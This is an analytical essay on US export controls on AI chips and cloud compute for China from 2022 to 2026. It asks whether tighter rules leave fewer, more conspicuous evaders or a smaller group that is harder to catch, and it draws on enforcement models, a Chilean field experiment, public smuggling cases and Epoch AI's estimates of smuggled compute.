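# How tighter controls on AI computing power change who evades them and how easily evaders are found

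## Controls on AI chips and cloud computing, and the ways around them

Export controls on AI chips let a government decide who may buy the specialised processors that companies use to train and run AI models. The processing power these chips supply is usually called compute. The United States has required a licence to ship the most advanced chips to China since October 2022, and in November 2026 it also began to restrict some rental of them over the internet. People have found ways around each set of rules, from small traders with a warehouse and a false invoice to large companies that their own government does not want to stop.

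Tighter rules could change that mix in two ways. Most evaders might give up, leaving a few who are easy to spot, or only the careless might give up, leaving those who would not have been caught anyway. The two outcomes can look the same in an enforcement agency's own case files. Suppose an agency finds 20 smugglers one year, tightens the rules, and finds 10 the next. If it caught one in five both years, the number of smugglers fell from 100 to 50. But if all 100 are still smuggling and have become better at hiding, it caught only one in ten the second year.

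An evader here is a person, firm or state body that obtains or uses compute in breach of a control. Residual evaders are those who still do so after controls are tightened. Their number can fall while the volume of chips they move rises, if the ones who remain are big, and their skill can change independently of both. The detection rate is the share of evaders, or of the volume they move, that an agency finds in a given period. Interdiction means stopping the evader or seizing the goods. Detection doesn't always make interdiction possible, since an American official may know a good deal about a buyer in Shenzhen and have no power to act.

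### Why governments can control AI chips

Few companies can make these chips, so a government has only a handful of places to watch. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has almost 90% of the world's capacity for leading-edge chips, according to *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a study from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, explains that three firms dominate the market for the high-bandwidth memory that goes into every advanced AI chip. Most of these manufacturers are foreign, but they depend on American equipment, and the foreign direct product rule lets the United States apply its controls to goods that foreign factories make with it.

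Price and scale also make large buyers easier to detect. Chinese customers have reportedly ordered Nvidia's H200, a 2024 chip, at around $27,000 each, and a state-of-the-art data centre can hold up to 100,000 chips and cost billions of dollars, according to CSIS. A buyer on that scale leaves bank records and needs a building with a great deal of power and cooling.

Much of this advantage disappears once a chip leaves its first owner. In a 2025 American case known as Operation Gatekeeper, prosecutors alleged that a network exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of chips to mainland China and Hong Kong. *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, an article by the American law firm Morrison Foerster, recounts that the network's members put an invented brand on the goods and declared them as "adapters". The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the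 US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, has to detect such schemes with a few hundred employees to cover trillions of dollars of exports. It therefore relies on sellers to do much of the detection through know-your-customer checks, in which a seller must establish who a customer is and who owns it.

An export licence is permission for a particular sale. Whether a seller needs one depends on the item, the destination, the user and the use. Newspapers describe a ban on chip sales to China, but the law imposes a licence requirement with a "presumption of denial", a declared policy of refusing applications unless there is a special reason to grant them. A government can therefore loosen the control a good deal by changing how it judges applications, without removing any chips from the list of controlled items.

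AI chips differ so much in processing power that a plain count of them means little. The H100-equivalent (H100e) instead expresses any set of AI chips as the number of Nvidia H100s, a 2022 chip, with the same processing power. An H200 counts as one because it is an H100 with more memory attached. IFP's figures for lost production of the H200 and the newer B200 imply that a B200 counts as about 2.3. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cites an estimate that the H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, has about a sixth of the H200's power, so 6,000 H20s make roughly 1,000 H100e. The unit's failure to count memory is a real defect, since a fast processor with slow memory spends much of its time waiting for data. The H20 kept its fast memory and is better at running finished models than its H100e value suggests.

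### The American controls, 2022 to 2026

On 7 October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring licences to export advanced AI chips, and the machines for making them, to China. It wanted to hold back China's military modernisation and surveillance, including whatever AI models might contribute to either. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), issued the following October and in force from 17 November 2023, changed the performance limits, extended the rules to more groups of countries, and applied the licence requirement to companies headquartered in China wherever they operate.

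The US both tightened and loosened its controls in 2025. In January the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a plan for licensing chips worldwide, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. On 9 April the government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to export its H20 chip to China. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments (Nvidia, 2025). The requirement also covered AMD's comparable MI308 (Fortune, 2025). Three months later the government largely reversed the decision, and Nvidia announced that Washington had assured it the licences would be granted. On 10 November BIS suspended for a year a September rule on the affiliates of blacklisted firms (Federal Register, 2025).

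A larger loosening followed on 15 January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for sales to China of the H200 and chips of similar or lower power. An independent American laboratory had to test samples, the Chinese recipient had to screen its own users, and shipments of a product to China could not exceed half of what the maker shipped to customers in the United States. Despite these fairly heavy conditions, the strongest chip that a Chinese firm could hope to buy lawfully was now about six times as powerful as the H20. The presumption of denial stayed in place for Chinese-owned companies outside China, so a firm might get a licence for H200s in Shanghai while its subsidiary in Singapore could expect a refusal.

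The AI Diffusion Rule had absorbed the 2023 license requirement for those subsidiaries of Chinese companies abroad, so when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped enforcing the rule in May 2025, exporters were unsure whether the older requirement still applied. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, stated that it did. Trade lawyers quoted in Liu's *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (2026) considered this a clarification with little new in it. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* described a loophole that the administration had left open for a year, with no way to tell how many chips had gone through it.

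The disagreement affects any count of evaders, because someone who uses a lawful gap is not an evader until a government closes it. A Chinese subsidiary that bought advanced chips in Malaysia in late 2025 without a licence was breaking the rules if the lawyers are right, but not if the gap was real. BIS let genuine data centre operators go on using the chips they already had, which makes the disagreement matter less for them.

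On 19 November 2026, BIS began requiring a licence for advanced chips anywhere in the world when the seller knows that a data centre will use them to provide significant compute to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The legal trade in H200-class chips faltered that same week. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reported that Nvidia had stopped shipping them to China despite holding American licences, after sales of $2.4 billion in the latest quarter.

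Morrison Foerster sees a clear long-term expansion of the controls, "albeit in fits and starts". That seems right for the range of activities controlled, but less obviously so for a company in Shanghai that wants chips, since its lawful options widened in January 2026 before they narrowed again. The term "tightening" is therefore vague unless one says which route got tighter and for whom.

### What a restricted buyer can do

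A company that wants more compute than the rules allow has roughly five options, some of them legal.

A developer facing tighter controls can stop seeking restricted chips, or at least make do with smaller models and better use of the chips it has. Chinese developers have done some of this. By mid-2025 their models scored close to American ones on standard tests, according to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025). However, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek had called the bans on advanced chips his main difficulty, not money.

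China can buy permitted chips, and it reportedly imported about a million downgraded Nvidia chips legally in 2024. The $2.4 billion of sales in the 2026 quarter would be somewhat under 90,000 chips at the reported H200 price. Tang and Tran describe reports that Beijing, too, restricts imports, approving them selectively and sometimes only if the buyer also takes Chinese chips. IFP notes that Nvidia paused H200 production in March 2026 while it waited for Beijing's approval.

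Chinese technology firms have rented computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, using the chips over a network so that the hardware never enters China. Before November 2026, many in the industry regarded this as lawful. BIS has since made claims about the legal status of those earlier arrangements that Morrison Foerster considers contestable, so some past renters may turn out to have been evading the controls. Tang and Tran cite reports that other customers linked to China were already concealing their identity behind intermediaries.

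By the standard used here, buying a chip made entirely in China does not breach an American rule, but a good part of the "domestic" supply depended on earlier evasion. AI Frontiers reports that, until 2024, a shell company working with Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, illegally obtained more than two million chips from TSMC. By comparison, the US Commerce Secretary told Congress that Huawei would produce only 200,000 AI chips in 2025.

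Finally, it can smuggle chips. Estimates of how much compute has reached China this way vary widely. The most common method is diversion, which means sending goods to a forbidden user or country after a sale that looked lawful. It often involves a front company, a firm that buys on behalf of a hidden customer. According to a 2025 indictment, one group bought chips through Janford Realtor, a Florida company that did no business in the chip industry, and drew up false contracts for customers in Malaysia and Thailand. In another case, the defendants' Californian company, ALX Solutions, was founded twenty days after the licence requirement for the chips it later shipped. Morrison Foerster lists both cases among the main prosecutions of that year.

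Buyers move between these courses as prices and risks change. When evaders switch to another route, place or method because one has closed, this is called displacement. Tang and Tran expect that tighter limits on renting could push some firms towards buying hardware, and so towards smuggling, while plentiful legal H200s could reduce demand for rented machines. Their forecast is based on incentives and not on measurements, but it makes case numbers even harder to interpret. A fall in smuggling prosecutions during 2026 might come from deterrence, from better hiding, or from Chinese companies being able to buy H200s legally for some months. A rise would also be ambiguous, because Congress raised the BIS budget by 23% for that fiscal year and an agency with more staff finds more violations.

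### How far a state stands behind an evader

The term "state-backed" evader covers three situations, and what an outside government can do differs a good deal between them. Writers on export controls often use the term without saying which situation they mean.

The weakest form of state involvement is tolerance, where a government knows about the evasion, or could easily find out, and does nothing to stop it. Industry sources told CSIS that Huawei, the chipmaker SMIC and other Chinese firms had set up networks of shell companies and partner firms inside China, which deceived American exporters into selling them equipment and components. Their account suggests that the Chinese government tolerated the evasion, but not that it was more involved than that. SMIC is partly state-owned, which is some reason to suspect greater involvement, but a state can own shares in a company without ordering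 its purchases.

Under protection, the government goes further and keeps the evader out of reach of arrest. In 2022 American prosecutors charged Artem Uss, a Russian businessman, with obtaining military technology from the United States for Russian buyers. He escaped from house arrest near Milan in March 2023, a day after an Italian court approved his extradition, and reappeared in Russia. The Russian constitution forbids extraditing citizens.

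Under direction, the state itself decides what to get. The Soviet Union did this on a large scale during the Cold War. Its Military-Industrial Commission listed the Western hardware and documents that Soviet weapons factories wanted, including microelectronics, and intelligence officers set out to collect them. Such a buyer has public money and need not make a profit, so higher prices alone are unlikely to deter it.

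A government that merely tolerates evasion can already defeat enforcement against buyers in its territory. In CSIS's reading of the US rules of December 2024, Washington did not expect Chinese firms in China to comply and aimed the rules at companies in the United States and allied countries, which risk fines and prosecution. In practice, the person a US court can reach is usually the seller, the freight forwarder or the data centre operator.

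## The argument that tightening exposes evaders, and the argument that it leaves the hardest to catch

Stricter rules make evasion more expensive, so some people stop. Whether the rest become easier to catch depends on who stops, and on what investigators can do with the time this frees up.

### Why fewer evaders might be easier to find

To evade a chip control, a trader has to register a company, forge paperwork, pay someone to repack the goods, and risk losing the shipment or going to prison. When a government adds licence requirements and inspections, evasion becomes more expensive and riskier, and traders who were barely making a profit give up. If the new rules also discourage some lawful business, there are fewer lawful shipments to hide the illegal ones among. The enforcement agency has the same staff and fewer suspects, so it can spend longer on each. This raises the risk for the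 remaining evaders, and a few more of them quit.

The part about staff time comes from research on crime. When an offence becomes more common, each offender's risk of punishment falls unless enforcement resources grow just as fast. Kleiman (2005) called this "enforcement swamping" in *When Brute Force Fails*. In his example, 1,000 commuters park illegally in a car park where a single attendant can write 100 tickets a day. Each commuter has a 10% chance of getting a $30 ticket, which is an expected loss of $3 a day. Parking legally costs $10 a day, so nobody has a reason to stop.

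Four attendants would raise the risk to 40% and the expected loss to $12. Once 200 commuters notice this and start to pay, the other 800 face a 50% risk and an expected loss of $15, so they have more reason to stop than the first 200 had. When nearly everyone parks legally, one attendant is enough again, because a lone offender is sure to get a ticket. With one attendant, the tipping point is 300 illegal cars, where the expected loss is exactly $10. A temporary increase in enforcement can therefore have a lasting effect, and the exposure argument amounts to a hope that tighter chip controls will provide such an increase.

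Kleiman later gave a version with only two people in *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2009). Al and Bob can each obey a rule at a cost of $10 or break it and risk a $15 penalty, and the authorities can punish only one person per round. If both break the rule, each has a 50% chance of punishment and expects to lose $7.50, which is less than the $10 cost of obeying, so both break it. The authorities then announce that if both offend, they will punish Al. Al obeys to avoid a certain $15 penalty. Bob would now be the only offender and certain to be punished, so he obeys too, and the authorities don't have to penalize anyone or hire more staff.

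Offenders also become more conspicuous as others drop out. *Strategic Enforcement* (Lemos and Stein, 2010) describes police who stop only the cars that are going conspicuously fast. Drivers slow down to avoid standing out, which makes those who don't more conspicuous, so some of them slow down too. With chips, the equivalent of speed is the size of an order. But unlike a speeding driver, a buyer who wants 100,000 chips can divide the order among 200 front companies, each no bigger than a small reseller.

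All of this depends on many evaders quitting. According to Tyler (2024), deterrence works, but less well than the public and policymakers tend to think. He cites a 1993 study of drug laws in which perceived risk explained only about 5% of the variation in who used drugs. Chip smugglers run businesses, so they probably pay more attention to risk than drug users do, but I know of no measurement that would settle this.

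### Why the evaders who remain might be harder to find

The opposing argument is that although many evaders will quit, the careless ones will go first. As an invented example, suppose smugglers buy a chip for $27,000 and resell it in China for $12,000 more. A careless smuggler who loses 30% of his chips to seizure makes about $300 per chip on average, while a careful one who loses 10% makes $8,100. The government then doubles both rates of loss, and the mark-up rises to $17,000 because fewer chips arrive. The careless smuggler now loses $9,400 per chip and stops, while the careful one makes $8,200, slightly more than before.

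The result depends on the mark-up rising, and it may not rise much if Chinese firms can legally rent compute or buy H200s instead. If it does rise, concealment methods that used to cost too much become worth paying for.

Evaders can also learn to avoid detection. Criminologists distinguish absolute deterrence, where someone avoids an offence altogether, from restrictive deterrence, where they only cut back on it to lower the risk of punishment. *Restrictive Deterrence in Drug Offenses*, a systematic review, warns that punishment can push people towards more insidious ways of offending. If a trader stopped sending chips through Hong Kong and started sending them through a working data centre in Malaysia, the trader would seem to an officer in Hong Kong to have quit.

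Fines may not deter state-backed buyers. Law and economics scholars often propose making up for a low detection rate with a bigger penalty. For example, if the normal fine is $10,000 and the authorities catch one violator in three, they should charge $30,000. Lemos and Stein note that American law may not allow money awards against state actors. A foreign government poses a more basic problem because it can pay its buyers' fines or keep the buyers out of reach of the authorities. Other costs may still matter to it, and the fear of sanctions has deterred some states from starting nuclear weapons programmes.

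Kleiman's two-person solution also fails if one buyer is protected. Suppose Al's government shields him, so the $15 penalty doesn't deter him. If the authorities plan to punish Al first, he offends anyway and uses up their only punishment, so Bob is free to offend too. They would do better to put Bob first and give up on deterring Al, but that prevents little of the evasion if Al buys 200 times as many chips as Bob.

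Lemos and Stein argue that officials who can pursue only a few violators tend to pick those whose guilt is easy to prove, which gives sophisticated violators "a practical immunity". Random tax audits also miss much of the most sophisticated evasion. If tighter controls leave an agency with no careless smugglers to pursue, it might turn to the capable ones, or it might fill its caseload with exporters who made mistakes on their forms.

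### An invented market before and after tightening

The two arguments are easier to compare with numbers. The market below is invented, and each group's detection rate stays the same throughout.

| | Small resellers | Brokers | State-backed buyers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips per evader each year | 500 | 5,000 | 100,000 | |
| Share of chips caught | 30% | 20% | 10% | |
| Evaders before | 100 | 20 | 2 | 122 |
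| Chips before | 50,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 | 350,000 |
| Chips caught before | 15,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 55,000 |
| Evaders after | 10 | 5 | 2 | 17 |
| Chips after | 5,000 | 25,000 | 200,000 | 230,000 |
| Chips caught after | 1,500 | 5,000 | 20,000 | 26,500 |

The number of evaders falls by 86%, but the number of chips falls by only 34% because the two biggest buyers stay. The share of chips the agency catches falls from 15.7% to 11.5%, even though nobody has become better at hiding. This is a composition effect, in which a group's average changes because some members leave, not because any member changes.

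Tightening can succeed even if the detection rate falls. The number of chips that get through drops from 295,000 to 203,500, which is what matters to a government concerned about China's total compute. But displacement could erase that gain. If the two state-backed buyers take over all the trade that the others gave up, 311,500 chips get through, more than before the rules changed.

If the other two rates stayed the same, the agency would need to catch about 15% of the state-backed buyers' chips, up from 10%, to return to its old overall rate. That may seem achievable, since the agency now has about seven times as many staff hours per evader.

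Suppose each hour of investigation gives an independent chance of finding a chip. If the agency used to catch a share *d* of a group's chips, it would now catch 1 − (1 − *d*)^(*a*/*c*). Here *a* is the ratio of the hours it now spends per evader to the hours it spent before, and *c* is the number of hours it now needs to do what one hour used to do, which rises as concealment improves.

If attention doubles and concealment stays the same, the agency catches 21.5% of all chips. If concealment also doubles, the rate returns to 11.5%, and if only concealment doubles, it drops to 6%. With the full sevenfold increase in attention, the agency would catch 57%. Evaders would have to become about five times harder to investigate for the rate to fall to the original 15.7%.

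On these assumptions, the exposure effect easily outweighs better concealment, but only if the agency can move the freed hours from one kind of case to another. An officer skilled at inspecting crates in an airport warehouse may be of little use in investigating a ministry's purchasing network in a country that won't admit him. If the agency can use only a fifth of the freed hours on the remaining evaders, an improvement in concealment of only about 60% cancels the benefit.

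### Finding evaders among honest buyers

Kleiman's car park attendant can see which cars are in the wrong place, but someone investigating chip sales has to start from warning signs that honest customers also show, such as a new company or an odd delivery address.

Suppose a check flags 90% of evaders and 5% of honest buyers. Among 10,000 buyers, 100 of them evaders, it produces 90 correct flags and 495 false ones, so about 15% of flags are right. If tightening cuts the number of evaders to 10 but the total stays at 10,000 buyers, the check produces 9 correct flags and about 500 false ones, so only 1.8% are right. If the number of honest buyers also falls, so that the 10 evaders are among only 500 buyers, about 27% of flags are right.

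The exposure argument depends on this last situation. In the middle one, 90% of the evaders have gone, but the number of flags falls only from 585 to about 508 because most flags were on honest buyers to begin with. An agency that can investigate 100 flags a year would find about 15 of the original 100 evaders. With the same effort it would find roughly 2 of the remaining 10, so the risk to each evader is hardly any higher. With only 500 buyers, it could investigate every flag and find 9 of the 10.

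Having fewer evaders therefore makes them easier to find only if the number of honest buyers also falls roughly in proportion. The evaders' skill matters too. If the remaining evaders know what the check looks for and it flags only 45% of them, the share of flags that are correct among the 500 buyers falls from 27% back to about 15%.

Chip controls don't always reduce the lawful trade in which evaders can hide. Under a complete ban, a rack of H200s in Shanghai is itself evidence of a violation. Once the United States began to license some H200 sales to China in January 2026, an investigator had to establish whether the chips were licensed. The growth of lawful data centres in Southeast Asia has a similar effect, since a large order from Malaysia no longer stands out. A government can tighten the rules on one route while lawful trade around it keeps growing.

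### What fish sellers in Chile learned

How evaders adapt is hard to measure because officials mostly see the ones they catch. In *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) addressed this problem by sending undercover shoppers to Chilean street markets. Chile bans the sale of Pacific hake every September, when the fish reproduces, and many stalls sold it anyway. In September 2015, the national fisheries service agreed to inspect markets on schedules the researchers assigned at random. Vendors caught selling hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings.

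The experiment covered 106 circuits, groups of vendors who move together between markets. Inspectors visited 83 circuits and did not visit the other 23. Of the 83, 39 were inspected on a predictable schedule and 44 on changing days. In a separate random split of the same 83, 34 got two visits a week and 49 got one. The shoppers made about 900 visits and tried to buy hake at each stall, including hake that wasn't on display.

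Inspections alone cut the share of stalls openly selling fresh hake by 17.8 percentage points, compared with markets that had neither inspections nor a consumer campaign. When the researchers also counted hidden and "frozen" hake, the fall was 13 points and no longer statistically significant. Inspectors had been lenient with vendors who put the fish on ice and said it dated from August, before the ban. *Enforcing Regulation under Illicit Adaptation* (Gonzalez Lira and Mobarak, 2018), an earlier version of the study, reports that the share of hake sellers using this excuse rose from 1.5% at the start of September to 71% in the last week. Stalls without a freezer were, if anything, more likely to offer "frozen" fish than stalls with one.

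Some of that rise could have come from open sellers giving up, which would leave the others as a larger share. That can't explain all of it, because 7.2% of vendors in the inspected circuits sold "frozen" hake and none did in markets far from any inspection. Vendors also changed their methods, in less than a month.

Unpredictable inspections reduced sales of hake in any form by 19.2 points. Predictable ones reduced them by 6 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The difference is significant (p = 0.036). Vendors facing a fixed schedule sold more on the days and in the markets that inspectors skipped. Unpredictable schedules cost the fisheries service about 10% more to run.

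The fall was 7 points with two visits a week and 16.2 points with one, so visiting more often seemed to backfire, but chance could easily have produced that gap (p = 0.28). The researchers' model shows how more visits could backfire. A vendor gains *v* from selling hake, expects an inspection with probability *θ*, and pays a fine *F* if the inspector finds the fish. Selling openly is worth *v* − *θF*. Hiding the fish costs *k* and avoids the fine with probability *g*, so it is worth *v* − *θF*(1 − *g*) − *k*, which is more than open selling when *θFg* is greater than *k*. Each visit raises *θ*, which discourages selling, but it also shows the vendor where inspectors don't look, which raises *g*.

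Surprise isn't always the best policy, even in theory. Wong points out in *Surprise! When do they work best for auditors?* that the best choice depends on how strongly people's misconduct responds to changes in the risk they expect. In Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's own model, an agency with very few inspectors does better in the long run by concentrating on one market and deterring sales there.

Fishmongers are very different from state-backed chip buyers, and the experiment doesn't show whether the most skilled vendors were the ones who carried on evading. It does support the claim that ordinary evaders learn quickly, and it shows that an agency can slow them down by changing its own routines, a point that proponents of the hardening argument tend to leave out.

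### Why surviving traders can mislead an observer

An evader may also last a long time because nearby inspectors are weak. Lukyanov (2026), in *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap*, models a firm and an inspector who interact repeatedly. The firm is either always honest or willing to cheat when it benefits from doing so. The inspector is either an able one who can choose how hard to try or a constrained one who rarely manages an audit. Neither knows which type the other is. An audit of a cheating firm finds the violation only some of the time, and a finding ends the relationship.

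Each period without an audit makes the firm more confident that its inspector is constrained. In one of Lukyanov's examples, a constrained inspector audits 10% of the time, and an able one who tries hard audits 70% of the time. If a firm initially thinks the two are equally likely, it expects an audit with probability 40%. After two periods without an audit, it is 90% sure that the inspector is constrained, and the probability it assigns to an audit falls to 16%. With the gains and penalties in that example, this is low enough to make cheating worthwhile. Lukyanov calls the result a capacity trap, in which the firm has stopped believing in the inspections even though an able inspector may be trying as hard as possible.

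The surviving cheats are then a misleading sample of all the firms that cheat. Suppose 100 firms cheat in every period, half facing constrained inspectors and half facing able ones, and an audit finds a violation 90% of the time. After two periods, about 41 of the first group are still trading, but only 7 of the second. About 86% of the survivors now face a constrained inspector, although no firm has become more skilled. An analyst who studied only these firms might conclude that they were good at concealment, when they were mostly lucky in where they set up.

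Honest firms also survive, because audits never find anything against them, so cheats with constrained inspectors can become a smaller share of all surviving firms even as their share of surviving cheats grows. In another of Lukyanov's examples, 20% of firms are honest at the start. After one period, cheats with constrained inspectors rise from 98% to 99.2% of surviving cheats but fall from 78.4% to 77.6% of all surviving firms. A long trading record is therefore weak evidence either way.

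The model fits chip smuggling imperfectly, because its game ends when a violation is found, while a smuggler who loses one front company can register another. Its distinction between a clean audit and a missing one applies better. A clean audit is some evidence that the firm is honest and that the inspector can do the job, but a missing audit provides no information about the firm. A list of violations omits both, so an export control agency that wants to learn from its records also has to log inspections that found nothing and those that never took place.

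## Chip smuggling into China from 2022 to 2026

Between 2022 and 2026, the known cases of chip smuggling into China grew from a few institutions buying small numbers of chips to an indictment over $2.5 billion of servers. The United States tightened its controls in October 2023 and again in April 2025. Over the same years, Nvidia made far more chips, and much faster ones, and journalists and prosecutors began to look for smuggled chips, so the growth in known cases can't be attributed to the controls alone.

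### From lawful sales to open resellers

Chinese companies had little reason to smuggle chips in the first year of the controls. The October 2022 rules covered Nvidia's A100 but not chips with slow enough connections to other chips, so Nvidia slowed the connections and sold the resulting chips in China as the A800 and H800. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that Chinese customers bought roughly 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s before BIS extended the rules to those chips in October 2023. It infers that smuggled chips began to accumulate in significant numbers only in 2024.

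A few institutions were evading the controls early on. In August 2024 C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, named 12 state-affiliated buyers of restricted Nvidia chips after reading more than 100,000 Chinese procurement documents. Reuters had found 10 such buyers that spring, mostly by reading tenders. According to investingLive, universities and research institutes had obtained the chips through resellers, inside servers made by Super Micro, Dell and Gigabyte. Both searches could find only buyers that had recorded what they were buying.

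The October 2023 rules probably explain much of the smuggling that followed. A company that had been buying H800s now had to settle for the weaker H20, rent chips abroad, or evade the controls. The largest American case fits this timing, since prosecutors date the Super Micro scheme from around October 2023, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because prosecutors can't charge anyone for sales that needed no licence, so the schemes they charge tend to date from when the rules began.

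By the middle of 2024, sellers in China could openly advertise chips that America restricts, because China does not forbid their resale. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most detailed study of the trade, collects newspaper counts of these sellers. In July the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25 of them. In August the New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell restricted chips and spoke to 11. One seller had customers who ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order for 2,000.

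Researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for AI chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. According to CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), sellers claimed to have an average of about 1,200 chips per listing for servers and 400 per listing for separate cards. Taken at face value, the listings imply that about 100,000 H100s were for sale in December 2024. CNAS considers the data patchy and probably unreliable, and several sellers could have advertised the same chips.

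The figure of 70 to 100 sellers covers only those willing to be seen, and it leaves out the people who moved the chips across the border. Without a similar count for 2023, we also can't tell which sellers were new and which were only newly noticed. Smuggling must also have depended partly on supply, because only chips that Nvidia had already made could be diverted. Epoch AI assumes that smuggling in 2024 followed H100 production three months behind, which puts 18% of the year's total in the first quarter and 33% in the last.

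### Larger schemes in 2025

In April 2025, the United States began requiring a licence to export the H20 to China, which cut off China's main lawful source of American chips. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese buyers had by then bought about 1.5 million H20s, equal to some 224,000 H100e. The Financial Times reported that suppliers in China sold over $1 billion of restricted chips between April and July, which Epoch AI converts to about 24,000 chips or 44,000 H100e. One seller, Gate of the Era, accounted for almost $400 million of those sales, whereas a year earlier newspapers had treated a seller who could fill an order for 2,000 chips as notable.

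The H20 ban is a natural explanation, and it has some support because demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall in July, when Washington lifted the ban. But Beijing then restricted H20 imports itself, and nobody is sure whether the smugglers' customers came back. However, the best-selling smuggled chip during the ban was the B200, which is more than twice as fast as an H100. Nvidia had only just begun shipping it in large numbers, and the United States had never allowed its sale to China. Chinese developers would surely have wanted it with or without the H20.

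In Epoch AI's central estimates, the number of smuggled chips rose from 169,000 in 2024 to 280,000 in 2025, an increase of 66%. Their total computing power tripled, from 159,000 to 480,000 H100e, because newer chips also raised the average per chip from 0.94 to about 1.7 H100e. Better chips therefore contributed slightly more to the growth than the increase in their number did. The ranges around these estimates overlap so much that even the direction of change is uncertain.

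Delays in reporting also make the shift from small sellers to large schemes look more sudden than it was, because some of the large schemes that seemed new in 2025 had begun earlier. The network in Operation Gatekeeper operated from October 2024 to May 2025, but prosecutors announced the case only in December 2025. In March 2026, they charged the Super Micro defendants over a scheme that had allegedly begun before anyone counted the shops. A reporter can find a shop through its website, but finding a false customer in a server maker's accounts usually takes a subpoena or an insider.

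It is unclear whether the number of evaders rose or fell after April 2025. Epoch AI assumes there were 38 to 150 active sellers in 2024 and uses a wider range of 20 to 200 for 2025, because newspapers published fewer counts and the market could have grown or shrunk. The known cases would fit either a market of fewer, bigger smugglers or one with the same small sellers as before plus a few very large ones.

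Malaysia, a common transit point, began requiring permits to ship American AI chips in 2025, under pressure from Washington. Its customs officers seized 72 servers worth 16.7 million Singapore dollars at Kuala Lumpur airport in June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). They stopped a second shipment that October, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). The servers were listed as "computer components" in the paperwork for the first shipment and as electric components in the paperwork for the second.

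Those labels are not much cleverer than the ones smugglers told reporters about in 2024, when they were shipping chips labelled as tea or toys. Because customs officers catch the cruder attempts, the seizures show that some careless smugglers were still in business after several rounds of tightening, but not that smuggling in general stayed crude. Sellers inside China had hardly changed their habits. *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*, published in November 2026 by the corporate data firm WireScreen, describes Chinese companies that still advertised restricted chips on their websites, a few of them offering delivery to Russia.

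### How Epoch AI estimates the total

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing power, estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had moved chips into China with the combined computing power of about 660,000 Nvidia H100s, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be roughly a third of the computing power inside China. Epoch AI combines two counts, one of smuggled chips leaving the lawful supply chain and one of smuggled chips reaching users in China. The two counts should roughly agree, because every smuggled chip has to do both.

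The first count, of diverted chips, starts with the 282,000 H100e in public allegations and lowers that figure to account for chips that may never have reached China. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the Super Micro servers got there. It assumes the same of anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 chips that Nvidia's auditors couldn't find when they visited Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. It then subtracts about another 20% for inaccurate reports and divides the remainder by the share of smuggling it expects to have become public.

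With the middle value at each step, Super Micro contributes about 106,000 H100e, Megaspeed 55,000 and the smaller cases 30,000, for a total of 191,000. Subtracting 20% leaves 153,000, and dividing by a detection rate of 25% gives about 610,000. Epoch AI instead uses a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with a new random value for each uncertain quantity. Its median is about 530,000, with a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

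The estimated total depends more on the detection rate than on any other input. The 153,000 implies a total of 1.5 million if investigators and reporters have found 10% of the smuggling, or 191,000 if they have found 80%. The study's main text uses that 10% to 80% range, but a footnote gives 10% to 60%, which would raise the low end of the estimate to 255,000. The discrepancy barely affects the central estimate because the median detection rate is about 25% in both.

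No one has measured what share of chip smuggling gets detected. Epoch AI used estimates that 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud get detected as a guide. It chose a higher figure than it would for drugs, reasoning that once investigators catch a regular smuggler, the records reveal earlier shipments too. That seems fair for a company with invoices and a warehouse, but less so for a foreign ministry or an army.

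The estimate also can't show whether tighter controls made smugglers harder to find, because it applies the same borrowed range of detection rates to both years. If known smugglers moved 30,000 H100e in each year but the detection rate fell from 40% to 15%, the true flow would have risen from 75,000 to 200,000 H100e.

The second count, based on resale, multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, the middle of the assumed range is about 75 sellers. Each sells between 204 and 12,000 chips a year, and the geometric mean of those two figures is about 1,600. Multiplying 75 by 1,600 gives 120,000 chips, but the total is higher because a few very large sellers raise the average. Epoch AI assumes that 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers and raises the total to account for the rest. For the months of the H20 ban, it also raises the upper limit per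 seller to 40,000 chips a year to include businesses the size of Gate of the Era.

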